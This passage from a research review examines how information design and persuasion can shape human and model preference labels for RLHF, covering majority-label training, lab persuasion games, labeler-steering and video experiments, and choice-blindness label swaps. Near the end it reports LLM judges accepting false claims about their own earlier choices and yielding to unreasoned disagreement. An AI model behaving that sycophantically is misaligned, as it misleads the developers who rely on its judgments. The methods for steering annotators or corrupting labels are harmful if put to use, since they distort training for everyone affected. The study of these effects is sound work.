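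A similar calculation applies to steering. If 60% of labels favor advice, it could be that 60% of people always favor it, or that people are identical and each signal independently has a 60% chance of persuading them. One label per person can't distinguish these two populations. With two labels per person on unrelated questions, both labels favor advice for 60% of people in the first population and 36% in the second.

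### Training on majority labels

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, when several annotators judge the same item, designers typically combine their judgments before feeding them to the reward model. One way is to keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then learns how often a majority favored the advice, so the result again depends on which annotators say yes together.

The table applies the earlier schemes for three respondents to the medical example. Three annotators judge each question, and the check passes all sound advice. Under every scheme except full disclosure, each annotator sees a pass on 3/7 of the unsound advice.

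| What the three annotators see | Labels used for training | Share for advice | Reward gap | Gap for unsound advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | All labels, or the majority's | 30% | −0.85 | no lower limit |
| Check results, under any scheme below | All labels | 60% | +0.41 | −0.29 |
| One result shown to all three | The majority's | 60% | +0.41 | −0.29 |
| Private results, coordinated | The majority's | 75% | +1.10 | +0.59 |
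| Private results, drawn independently | The majority's | 58% | +0.30 | −0.43 |

Coordinating the signals does not help the elicitor if the developer trains on all the labels, but it more than doubles the gap if the developer trains on majority labels. With majority labels, coordination also gives unsound advice a positive gap, so a developer who can observe the state no longer gets the right sign.

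The differences grow when each question has many annotators. The coordinated share approaches 90%, for a gap of about +2.2, while the independent share falls to about 30%, for a gap of about −0.85, the same as under full disclosure. Majority labels help an elicitor who can decide exactly which annotators see a pass, but they can cancel the effect of steering if the elicitor sends each annotator an independent signal.

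Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework includes both ways of using labels. As the noise in annotators' choices approaches zero, anonymous RLHF approaches a rule that settles each question by the average of the votes. That rule and majority rule both belong to a family they call voting by issues, but majority rule turns a 51% share into a full win. They prove that every rule in the family is strategyproof, meaning no annotator can gain by misreporting her preferences. Strategyproofness does not protect against an elicitor who changes what annotators sincerely believe.

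### Persuasion between models

A separate group of papers applies the same theory to AI systems without eliciting anyone's preferences. *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as the first to integrate Bayesian persuasion with alignment. A small language model, the Advisor, learns what information to give a larger one, the Receiver, to improve the Receiver's answers. The developer trains only the Advisor, so the method also works with a Receiver whose parameters the developer cannot access.

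For each problem, another language model writes seven "information items", each stressing a different aspect of how to solve it. The item drawn for the problem serves as the state. The rest follows the standard persuasion model with the Advisor as sender, except that the Advisor does not know the Receiver's utility function.

Bai and colleagues prove that a theoretical version of the method has total regret of at most order m^(3/2) √(T log T) over T rounds, where m is the number of responses open to the Receiver. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on average regret per round halves when T quadruples but grows eightfold when m quadruples. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts. Bai and colleagues argue that length limits and grouping texts with the same meaning make m finite, but a finite m can still be too large for the bound to be useful. The algorithm they ran also differs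 from the one in the proof.

In their experiments, GPT-2 as the Advisor improved the performance of a range of larger models by an average of 16.1% in mathematics and 13.7% in writing code. A stronger Advisor, Phi-2, achieved average gains of 22.5% on GSM8K and 39.0% on MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and 24.7% on the programming test HumanEval. These gains show that the signals helped the Receivers solve problems, but they do not establish that the Receivers updated by Bayes' rule, since a useful hint could also help a model that does not.

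Bai and colleagues apply persuasion to a machine Receiver rather than to annotators. They judge the result by whether the Receiver's answers are correct, so nobody's expressed preference changes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also treats machines as the receivers and uses Bayesian persuasion to describe how a party could shape their decisions by choosing what information they get. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) makes the language model the sender and builds a benchmark of how well it changes opinions.

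Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, applies information design methods to a choice in training. A developer can build preferences into the training objective, or train a system to make calibrated predictions and apply preferences to them afterwards. Gans gives conditions under which separating predictions from preferences is optimal. The reward model in the medical example combines them instead. Its single score for advising reflects both how annotators value sound and unsound advice and how likely they think the advice is to be sound, given what the elicitor has led them to believe.

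## Laboratory tests: do people and language models respond as the theory says?

The theory assumes that respondents update by Bayes' rule and say yes as soon as their posterior reaches their threshold. Economists have tested this with guessing games played for small cash prizes. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego ran one of the first of these tests (*Rules and Commitment in Communication*, 2022) and also varied how firmly the elicitor was committed.

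### A game with three balls

In the main experiment, which their 2019 working paper describes in detail, 384 students at New York University played in pairs. An urn holds two blue balls and one red ball, and the computer draws one. The respondent guesses its color and earns $2 if she is right. The elicitor earns $2 whenever the respondent guesses red. Before the draw, the elicitor uses sliders to set how often each color of ball will produce the message "red", "blue" or one that names no color. The respondent sees these settings and states her guess for each message she might receive.

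This is the single-panelist problem with a prior of 33% and a threshold of 50%. The elicitor's best rule always sends "red" when the ball is red, and sends it half the time when the ball is blue. A respondent who sees "red" is indifferent between guessing red and blue, and if she follows the message she guesses red 67% of the time. Under full disclosure she would guess red 33% of the time.

The experiment had six versions, and each student played only one. In some versions, the elicitor's original rule always determined the message. In others, it had an 80% or 20% chance of doing so, and otherwise the elicitor learned the color and could secretly change the rule. The versions also differed in whether the elicitor could lie about the color or only withhold it. Students played 25 rounds with changing partners and saw the full results after each one. Fréchette and colleagues analyzed the last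 ten rounds.

In theory, commitment should lead elicitors who can lie to give more information, because nobody would believe them otherwise. It should lead elicitors who can only withhold information to give less, because it frees them from the pressure that leads to unraveling. With full commitment, both should give the same amount. The table shows this amount as the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make, so respondents' mistakes don't affect it. A value of 1 means the messages reveal the color, and 0 means they are useless for guessing it.

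| Chance that the announced rule applies | Elicitor can lie: predicted | Observed | Elicitor can only withhold: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both effects go in the predicted direction, but the increase is only 68% of the predicted size and the decrease only 26%. Most elicitors understood what commitment was for. In the 80% version with lying, their announced rules had an average correlation of 0.43, which fell to 0.02 when they could revise the rule after seeing the ball.

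The largest surprise is the gap between 0.34 and 0.77 in the last row, where the theory predicts no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of it to "commitment blindness", meaning that some elicitors behave as if nobody would hold them to their rule. In the 80% version with lying, 46% of the observed strategies were close to the one the theory predicts. In another 30%, the elicitor said "red" whatever the color, both before and after the draw, so the messages carried no information. When elicitors could only withhold, commitment blindness had the opposite effect. A third of the strategies revealed the red ball, although hiding it some of the time would have made silence persuasive. A general dislike of lying doesn't explain the gap, because elicitors who could lie were less informative than predicted, and such a dislike would have made them more informative.

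These elicitors were students with an hour or two of practice. A company that runs thousands of labeling tasks can test which rules work, so the students' mistakes are weak evidence about what a professional elicitor would do.

### How often respondents follow

In a supplement to the article, Fréchette and colleagues study respondents more closely in a simpler version of the experiment, with 70 participants, full commitment and only the messages "red" and "blue". A Bayesian guesses red whenever the posterior probability of red is above 50% and never when it is below. Participants guessed red 57% of the time when it was above 50% and 11% of the time when it was below. The message's name also affected their guesses. When the evidence favored red, they guessed red 62% of the time after the message "red" but only 38% after "blue", even though they could see the rule that generated both messages.

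These rates give a rough idea of how much an elicitor can gain from real people. On average, respondents followed "red" 62% of the time and guessed red 5% of the time after an unfavorable "blue". At those rates, the theory's best rule produces red guesses about 43% of the time, compared with the 67% the theory predicts, and full disclosure produces them about 24% of the time. The true gap between the two rules is probably narrower, because respondents follow strong evidence more often than weak evidence, but it does not disappear. When Fréchette and colleagues estimated what elicitors would earn from different rules, given how respondents behaved, partly informative rules earned the most, full disclosure earned less, and uninformative rules earned the least.

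Most respondents departed from Bayes' rule, but in a fairly consistent way. Nearly nine in ten made more than 80% of their guesses as though they had a personal threshold for guessing red. Only a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of a Bayesian's. Some of the others were skeptical and required more evidence than a Bayesian would, while some were gullible and required less.

Everyone in this version had the same prior and payoffs, so their thresholds differed because they handled the evidence differently. A panel whose members all want the same thing may therefore behave like the earlier panel with varied thresholds, where the agency gained little from giving everyone the same test.

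The spread also changes the elicitor's best rule. In the main experiment with lying and full commitment, the best reply to actual respondents had a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. That means sending "red" for about 37% of blue balls, so a Bayesian who receives "red" believes there is a 57% chance that the ball is red. The elicitor needs a margin above the threshold, much like an agency that is unsure of its panelists' priors.

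In another version, with 72 participants, Fréchette and colleagues made respondents harder to persuade by paying only 67 cents for a correct guess of red, which raised the threshold to 75%. Elicitors gave more information, as the theory predicts. The gap between the average posterior for red balls and for blue balls grew from 30 to 42 percentage points, while the theory predicted growth from 25 to 63.

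### Simpler tasks and other experiments

Some other experiments found behavior closer to the theory. In Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), elicitors without a competitor used noisy signals, and respondents followed their suggestions. When two elicitors revealed information one after the other, they revealed more in total than a single elicitor did.

In Nguyen's *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (2017), the elicitor chooses how accurate a signal will be in each of two states, and the respondent sees that choice before guessing. According to Fréchette and colleagues, Nguyen let elicitors pick from a short menu of rules, and a large fraction picked well given how respondents behaved. They also describe an experiment by Au and Li in which elicitors chose the posteriors directly, so respondents did not have to apply Bayes' rule. The results still conflicted with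 the standard theory, which Au and Li had extended to include reciprocity.

Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, in *Incentives or Persuasion?*, compared using information to persuade people with paying them. The two methods are parallel in theory, but elicitors did better by persuading, and respondents seemed to demand more when the elicitor offered money. This matters because the test that is best for the elicitor in theory leaves the respondent with no gain. People may be more willing to accept such a bargain when the elicitor offers information than when the elicitor offers money. Fréchette and colleagues note that elicitors' choices in this experiment were close to the theory's predictions on average, but that its simple design built parts of the predicted behavior into the task.

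These experiments provide ready-made menus and precomputed posteriors, which removes the hardest steps, so they mainly test whether people act on the incentives once someone else has done the calculation. A professional elicitor is closer to that position than a respondent is, since a respondent usually has to work out alone what a result means.

### Evidence that someone has selected

In the versions with full commitment, respondents could see the rule that produced each message. An elicitor who withholds bad results without saying so instead relies on respondents not to ask why those results are missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), an experiment cited by Fréchette and colleagues, found that respondents are not skeptical enough when an elicitor says nothing, and that elicitors withhold more as a result.

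In the earlier example of a safety score from 1 to 5, suppose the panelist takes silence to mean a score of 2.5. Agencies with a 1 or a 2 then stay silent and all the others disclose. The silent agencies have an average score of 1.5, so she overrates them by one point. She is still skeptical, since she rates them below the overall average of 3, but she doesn't rate them low enough.

The same failure appears outside the laboratory. Fréchette and colleagues cite research on nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which businesses disclosed less than full unraveling would require.

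The three-ball game cannot measure the size of this error, even in the versions where elicitors could only withhold information and had little commitment. When the elicitor is silent, a respondent who ignores selection keeps her prior of 33% on red, so she guesses blue. A fully skeptical respondent also guesses blue. If the prior were above 50%, the naive respondent would guess red and the skeptic would still guess blue, so the same game could distinguish them.

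*Persuasion Bias in Science* tests a case closer to commissioned research. A researcher who wants an evaluator's approval has private information and can influence which sample the evaluator sees. Researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but evaluators deviated from it significantly, and the researcher always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample. Evaluators discounting selected evidence too little would explain this, though they could have departed from the theory in other ways.

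### Language models that argue for a position

Language models make it easy to run such tests on thousands of conversations. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, one model (the elicitor) tries to move another (the respondent) toward supporting a claim. The 475 test cases come from four collections of human arguments and debates. The respondent rates its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the result is the change from its starting position.

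| Elicitor | Respondent | Change after one message | Change after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

The effect of a message depends as much on the respondent as on the elicitor. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B more than six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B, so the scores don't measure an elicitor's persuasive power in general. Newer models have since replaced all of these elicitors.

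The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to persuade Llama-3.1-8B. The small model's average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Against Mistral-7B, which was not used in training, its gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67.

The study uses Bayesian persuasion as its framework, but shifts this large are hard to explain by Bayesian updating. Suppose the respondent reports its expected position, rounded to the nearest whole number. Under Bayesian updating, its expected position after persuasion must, on average, equal its expected position before. Rounding can change each of the two answers by at most half a point, so information alone could raise the average answer by no more than one point. Several of the measured shifts are larger. Either the claims were better supported than the respondent models first believed, or their answers don't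 track their beliefs in this simple way, or they didn't allow for the other model arguing for one side.

The respondent in these conversations was a language model. The researchers recruited 45 people, but only to read 149 transcripts and judge whether the model had changed its position reasonably. Their ratings suggest that it moved in sensible directions and by sensible amounts, but they don't show that a person reading the same arguments would have moved as far.

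### Stating the rule in the conversation

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the elicitor describe its rule in its message, since ordinary conversation has no sliders to show it. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance he will still call it good. If the listener believes that this is his rule, his praise is equivalent to a test that passes every good car and 80% of the bad ones.

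He and colleagues tested two versions of this method, one with explicit calculations and one that makes the same argument in everyday language. They compared both with a simple appeal and with a stronger message that used rhetorical tactics. The elicitor and the respondent were again language models. The table shows how often respondents who had been told about Bayesian persuasion accepted in a test of 1,000 scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.1. In the first column, the elicitor received the priors and payoffs, and the respondent received its own payoffs. In the second, both had to infer this information from the story.

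| Type of message | Payoffs given | Payoffs inferred |
|---|---|---|
| States a rule, with calculations | 98% | 89% |
| States a rule, in everyday language | 85% | 98% |
| Rhetorical tactics | 38% | 74% |
| Simple appeal | 21% | 62% |

He and colleagues also tested whether the calculations were persuasive because they were correct. In 100 scenarios with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on both sides, correct calculations won acceptance 80% of the time and incorrect ones 56%, so respondents noticed errors. But irrelevant calculations in the same format won acceptance 75% of the time. He and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes more from the appearance of authority than from correct Bayesian reasoning.

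Nothing binds the elicitor to the rule it announces, and it knows the state when it writes the message. A seller with a bad car could claim to lie only 10% of the time just as easily as one with a good car. A rational listener who knows the seller wants a sale would ignore the claim, just as the panelist ignores a pass that the agency could have made up. High acceptance rates therefore show that these models trust a stated rule, not that they respond correctly to a real commitment.

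The rates also look too high for Bayesian respondents. A Bayesian's posteriors must average to its prior. If it would have refused without a message, it can therefore accept 98% of the time only if it was almost persuaded at the start, assuming good and bad states come up as often as it expects. He and colleagues found that small models in particular tend to accept too readily, which inflates the success rates.

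They also asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers preferred messages that stated a rule 63% of the time and rated the everyday-language version highest for emotional resonance. Model judges favored the version with calculations more than the researchers did. A developer who used models to predict which briefing would sway human respondents might therefore choose the wrong one.

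Other work gives models the rule as a fixed part of the game. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (He and colleagues, 2026) writes the elicitor's rule into the respondent model's instructions. This brings the test closer to the theory because the respondent has no reason to doubt the rule. *Information Bargaining* (2025) also lets the respondent move first by saying it will follow the signals only if the elicitor commits to a particular rule. This reverses the usual balance of power, in which only the elicitor makes an offer.

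### From colored balls to opinions

Players in the game with three balls knew the exact prior, but a real elicitor has to guess it. In theory, if all respondents have the same threshold, a small error in that guess can leave the elicitor with no yes answers. The laboratory results suggest that this danger is smaller in practice, because people's thresholds differ even when their payoffs are identical.

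Respondents in the laboratory could also see the elicitor's rule for selecting information, or at least the rule it had announced. The results therefore apply best to an elicitor that publishes how it selected its evidence, such as an agency that announces its test in advance. People who label data or answer a poll seldom know what the organizer left out. The experiments on withheld information are more relevant to them, and suggest that the theory understates how much an elicitor can influence answers.

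The students earned $2 for each correct guess and saw the right answer after every round, so they had practice and a reason to be careful. Someone who tells a pollster whether AI should give medical advice earns nothing for being well informed and may never learn whether the evidence was misleading. With less reason to think, respondents might follow the elicitor's suggestion more often, or they might ignore the evidence and answer from habit, and the experiments with balls don't show which.

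A guess about a ball also has a correct answer, and the payments determine exactly what each player should want. This makes mistakes easy to measure, but the experiments cannot detect changes in players' values and leave little room for differences in how they understand the question.

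## Controlled experiments on people who label data for AI

Someone who labels data for AI usually picks the "better" of two texts or two pieces of behavior and first has to decide what "better" means, while a player who guesses the color of a ball knows exactly what the question means. Experiments on labelers therefore cover more than changes of belief, which are the only changes that count as information design in the strict sense. In some experiments, researchers instead changed the question or altered the record of the answer, both of which an elicitor can also control.

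### Two ways to judge a path

In the grid game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a delivery vehicle moves one cell at a time. Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the game. The researchers use a coin and a goal to show that two sensible rules can rank the same drives differently.

Suppose the vehicle is five moves from the goal. On path A, it picks up a coin and is six moves from the goal after three moves. On path B, it drives straight toward the goal for three moves. One rule, partial return, adds up the points earned within the path. Path A earns −3 + 1 = −2 and path B earns −3, so A is better. The other rule, regret, measures how many points a path's decisions lose compared with the best possible play. At the start, the vehicle can finish with at most 50 − 5 = 45 points. After path B it can still finish with 45, so B has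 a regret of 0. After path A it can finish with at most −2 + 50 − 6 = 42, so A has a regret of 3 and B is better under this rule.

A learning algorithm has to assume one of these rules. The usual versions of the rules apply the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference in partial return or regret between the two paths. On this pair, an algorithm that assumes partial return predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time, and one that assumes regret predicts about 5%. If most people pick B, the first algorithm will infer from this pair that coins lose points.

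Before asking for any preferences, the researchers taught every participant how many points each event was worth, but they did not give the learning algorithm this information. They could therefore work out which answer each rule required and check whether the algorithm recovered the true points. The lessons fixed what participants were supposed to want, as the payments did in the laboratory games, so the experiments cannot show how people would weigh values of their own.

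### Steering labelers toward one rule

In the first experiment, the researchers showed some participants a statistic next to each path without telling them to use it. Of the participants they analyzed, 39 saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Each person compared 35 to 50 pairs of paths.

In the second experiment, ten people learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten received neither lesson. The lessons included a worked example, practice with feedback and a warning against using the other rule. Each person then labeled 50 pairs with no statistics on display. The final question also named the rule, for example "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment does not separate the effect of the lessons from that of the wording.

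A third experiment tested whether the lessons carried over to a new task. After the same training, another thirty people compared a spaceship's paths in a game with different point values. The fourth experiment, described earlier, had nine people per group and compared question wordings that asked about "immediate outcomes", "decision-making" or simply which path people preferred.

The table shows how often people's answers matched the rule the researchers were aiming for. The last column shows whether an algorithm that assumed this rule learned better point values from the steered answers than from the unsteered ones.

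| What the researchers changed | Target rule | Match without steering | Match with steering | Better point values learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic on display | Partial return | 49% | 75% | Yes |
| Statistic on display | Regret | 56% | 76% | Yes |
| Lessons | Partial return | 54% | 76% | No |
| Lessons | Regret | 69% | 75% | Yes |
| Lessons, then a new task | Partial return | 60% | 86% | Yes |
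| Lessons, then a new task | Regret | 73% | 73% | Yes |
| Wording only | Partial return | 55% | 65% | Yes |
| Wording only | Regret | 70% | 69% | Yes |

The displays and the lessons had statistically significant effects for both rules (p < 0.01) when people labeled the game they had learned. In the new game, only the lessons in partial return had a significant effect. Changing the wording had a significant effect only for partial return (p < 0.05).

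Both displays were accurate, yet each drew answers toward the number it showed. This resembles the earlier case of an algorithm that highlights some true features of a house and omits others, but it is not a clear case of information design. Participants already knew the point values and could see both paths, so in principle they could have calculated either number themselves. The display saved them that effort and suggested what to judge by, which mostly amounts to changing the question. The regret display may also have corrected some beliefs, because the researchers designed the game so that the best route is hard to spot. Developers could not use either display in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn.

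Lessons don't have this drawback, but they can lead labelers to follow a rule they only sometimes agree with. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, but people taught partial return still followed it in about three quarters of their answers.

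The researchers suspect that the regret lessons didn't carry over to the spaceship game because they tired people out. On seven-point scales, participants in the regret group reported more difficulty focusing than those in the partial return group (2.4 versus 1.2) and less skill at calculating their statistic (4.6 versus 6.0). There was also less room for improvement, since people without lessons already followed regret 73% of the time.

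Wording can also have effects that the elicitor didn't intend. In another version of the game, tunnels send the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision can have a bad result. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. The question moved answers significantly toward regret, but only slightly, and not significantly, toward the intended rule. Asking about "decision-making" was supposed to encourage regret, but it lowered the match with regret from 66% to 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

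All the experiments except the first had few participants, and the significance tests count answers instead of people. When each person gives 50 answers, one or two unusual participants can strongly influence the results. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people in the experiment with lessons and 33 of 60 in the one on wording for failing comprehension or attention checks. Among those who took lessons, they excluded 9 of 19 from the partial return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people left in each group may therefore have differed in more than the rule they learned.

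### When conforming answers teach the wrong values

To judge the learned point values, the researchers calculated the best driving strategy under those values and scored it by the true points. They called a strategy near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. Steering usually made near-optimal strategies more common. The exception was the group taught partial return. Its answers matched that rule far better than unsteered answers did, but the algorithm that assumed partial return still learned poor values from them.

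The researchers attribute much of this failure to the pairs of paths that people compared. If two paths both have three moves, adding the same amount to the value of every move does not change the difference between their totals, so the researchers cannot tell from the answers whether a move loses a point or earns one. This matters for driving because a vehicle that earns points for each move has a reason never to reach the goal. Comparing a path that ends early with one that continues can settle the question, but the researchers had drawn most paths at random, and too few pairs were of this kind.

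They tested this explanation by adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early, labeled according to partial return and the true points. With these, the algorithm produced near-optimal strategies more often for every group and every amount of data. An elicitor can therefore persuade people to answer exactly as an algorithm assumes and still train a system badly by asking about the wrong pairs.

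In the spaceship game, the regret lessons improved the learned values even though the match did not change. With only ten people per group, this could be luck.

These findings apply mainly to tasks with several steps. Most human feedback for language models concerns a single reply, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between the rules largely disappear in that case. The differences would matter more for models that learn from comparisons of long conversations or multi-step work.

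### Changing what labelers believe about a system

Dandekar and colleagues ran the clearest test of beliefs, studying how people's confidence in a self-driving car affects the driving they prefer. They randomly divided participants into three groups. The first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and safely overtaking a slower car. The second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. All three groups learned that their answers would help improve a self-driving car.

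Participants then compared 15 pairs of drives in a simulator. Every drive was legal and ended without an accident. In each pair, one car saved time with a risky maneuver and the other drove more cautiously. In one pair, a car overtook a slow driver on a single-lane road while the other stayed behind. The pairs were the same whichever video participants had seen, so a difference between the groups had to come from the video.

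The researchers recruited 259 people, removed those who failed attention checks and analyzed 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the crash viewer was 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The study therefore shows that the choice between the two videos affects the preferences people express, but not how far either video moves people from the view they would otherwise have held.

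To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the researchers asked the two groups that saw a video which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4 then rated how safe each written answer made the car sound, and it gave lower ratings to answers from people who had seen the crash. This supports the belief explanation but doesn't rule out others, since a crash might also make people think about safety in general. The researchers could have shown a further group a crash involving a different car, which that group's answers would not help to train. If the effect had disappeared in that group, the evidence that beliefs about the original car caused it would have been stronger.

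Another weakness of the analysis is that the researchers kept only the answers in which participants said they were extremely confident, because they considered less confident answers a sign of inattention. The videos may have affected confidence as well as preferences, in which case the three groups' remaining answers would not be fully comparable.

This experiment changed participants' beliefs, so it is the closest of these studies to information design. It still leaves out parts of the theory. The participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the video, so a careful viewer would have wondered whether the crash was typical or the worst of a hundred drives. The researchers also did not train a car on the answers, so the study cannot show which group's labels would have made a car drive better.

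### Which beliefs labelers should have

Dandekar and colleagues also argue that the ideal beliefs for labelers are those that lead to the best system that training on the given comparisons can produce. In the earlier cliff example, labelers who assume perfect driving may teach an imperfect car to take the dangerous road.

They prove a limit, in a simple setting, on how much a labeler's mistake can reduce the trained system's reward. If a labeler misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ, the system's expected total reward falls short of the best attainable by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight placed on the next step's reward relative to the current one. If γ is 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the misjudgment. The proof assumes that labelers make no random errors and that the system learns each situation separately. Neural networks don't learn this way, so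 a mistaken label for one situation can also affect their behavior in others.

They then simulated the problem on a 7 × 7 grid with one goal and two cliffs. The agent made a certain share of its moves at random, regardless of what it had learned. A simulated labeler assumed either the correct share or a wrong one. The table shows the average reward after training.

| Agent's random moves | Labeler assumes none | Labeler assumes the true share |
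|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents, but for the agent with 10% random moves, it was better to assume it made none. Too little confidence in the agent also lowered the reward, which fell from 7.92 to 1.71 when the agent made no random moves and the labeler assumed 30%. This was the largest loss in the simulation. An elicitor who shows labelers only failures could therefore do as much harm as one who hides them.

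The theory also complicates the researchers' own advice to show labelers a representative sample of the system's current behavior. Early in training, a representative sample could make labelers too pessimistic, because the beliefs that matter are about what the system will be able to do after training. Dandekar and colleagues suggest repeating the demonstrations as training proceeds, which would keep reducing this error.

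### Telling people that their answers train an AI

An elicitor can also change people's answers by telling them what the answers are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything, so someone who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Participants received offers from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals.

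The researchers ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' university. Participants who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained anything.

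The researchers had changed what participants believed their answers would do, but not what they believed about the options, since the offers were worth the same to both groups. In effect, this changed the question from "Will I take this dollar?" to something closer to "What should this AI learn to offer?" Strategic voters in the earlier theory also consider what their answers will do.

The reason people changed their behavior is less clear. The researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool warns in WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future behavior. The experiment may have only brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, which would also fit with the effect outlasting the training.

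The result means that two datasets about the same choices can differ even when everyone responds honestly. A model trained on people who know they are teaching it would probably learn to make fairer offers than one trained on records of people playing for themselves. Which dataset is better depends on whether the developer wants to predict what people accept or learn what they think an AI should do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this research as one reason to treat human feedback as a survey measurement that depends on the survey's design.

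### Changing the recorded answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) misreported people's own choices to them without changing the facts or the question. The experiment follows earlier psychological research on "choice blindness", in which people picked the more attractive of two faces, and researchers then swapped the faces so that people explained their choice while looking at the one they had rejected. People failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

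Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better AI response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the response the person had rejected.

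Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. One participant, comparing two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, chose the one that said Venus shines brightly in the morning. The next page instead showed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

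Such cases were a minority. The table shows how language models, with some manual checking, classified the reasons that people gave after a swap.

| Reason given after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Says that the response is not the one selected | 9% |
| Fits the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

Only about one reason in five clearly defended the wrong response. More often, people praised the response they had originally picked, which was no longer on the screen. Nine people who had raised no objection during the task also described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% therefore measures how often people failed to correct the swap, not how often they changed their minds.

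For someone collecting labels, the missing correction is the problem, because a wrong label does the same damage whether or not the labeler privately noticed it. Wu notes that professional labeling systems, unlike this experiment, often keep both responses on the screen and usually do not ask for written reasons. Keeping both responses visible should make swaps easier to notice, while asking for reasons could make them easier or harder to notice.

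The swap is a deception, so it falls outside information design. A dishonest elicitor could change the stored labels without showing them to anyone, so it would not need a swap. The experiment is more relevant to accidental errors. If a software fault reverses some labels, showing people their recorded choices one at a time may not reveal it. A swap might also change what people want later. Wu cites earlier experiments in which reversed choices of faces carried over into later choices and reversed political answers shifted voting intentions. Wu did not test whether swapped AI responses have a similar effect.

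### Language models as judges

Developers can use language models instead of people to compare responses. Wu tested fifteen such models on 200 pairs. Each model first picked a response and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

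The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. In another test, Wu had the models state only their choice at first, without reasons. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost always objected, so not every model relied on its earlier reasons to reject the claim.

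Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated which response a model had chosen, but added "I think Response [opposite] is much better" and suggested that it reconsider. Half of the thirteen models with valid results gave in at least 91% of the time. Wu excluded two other models because a coding error had combined this pressure with the false claim. Many models that resisted a false claim about their choice therefore abandoned the choice when someone disagreed with it. An opinion can be evidence, but it is hard to see why one given without reasons should settle nearly every comparison. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

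### How many wrong labels it takes

Wu's last set of experiments measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed at random.

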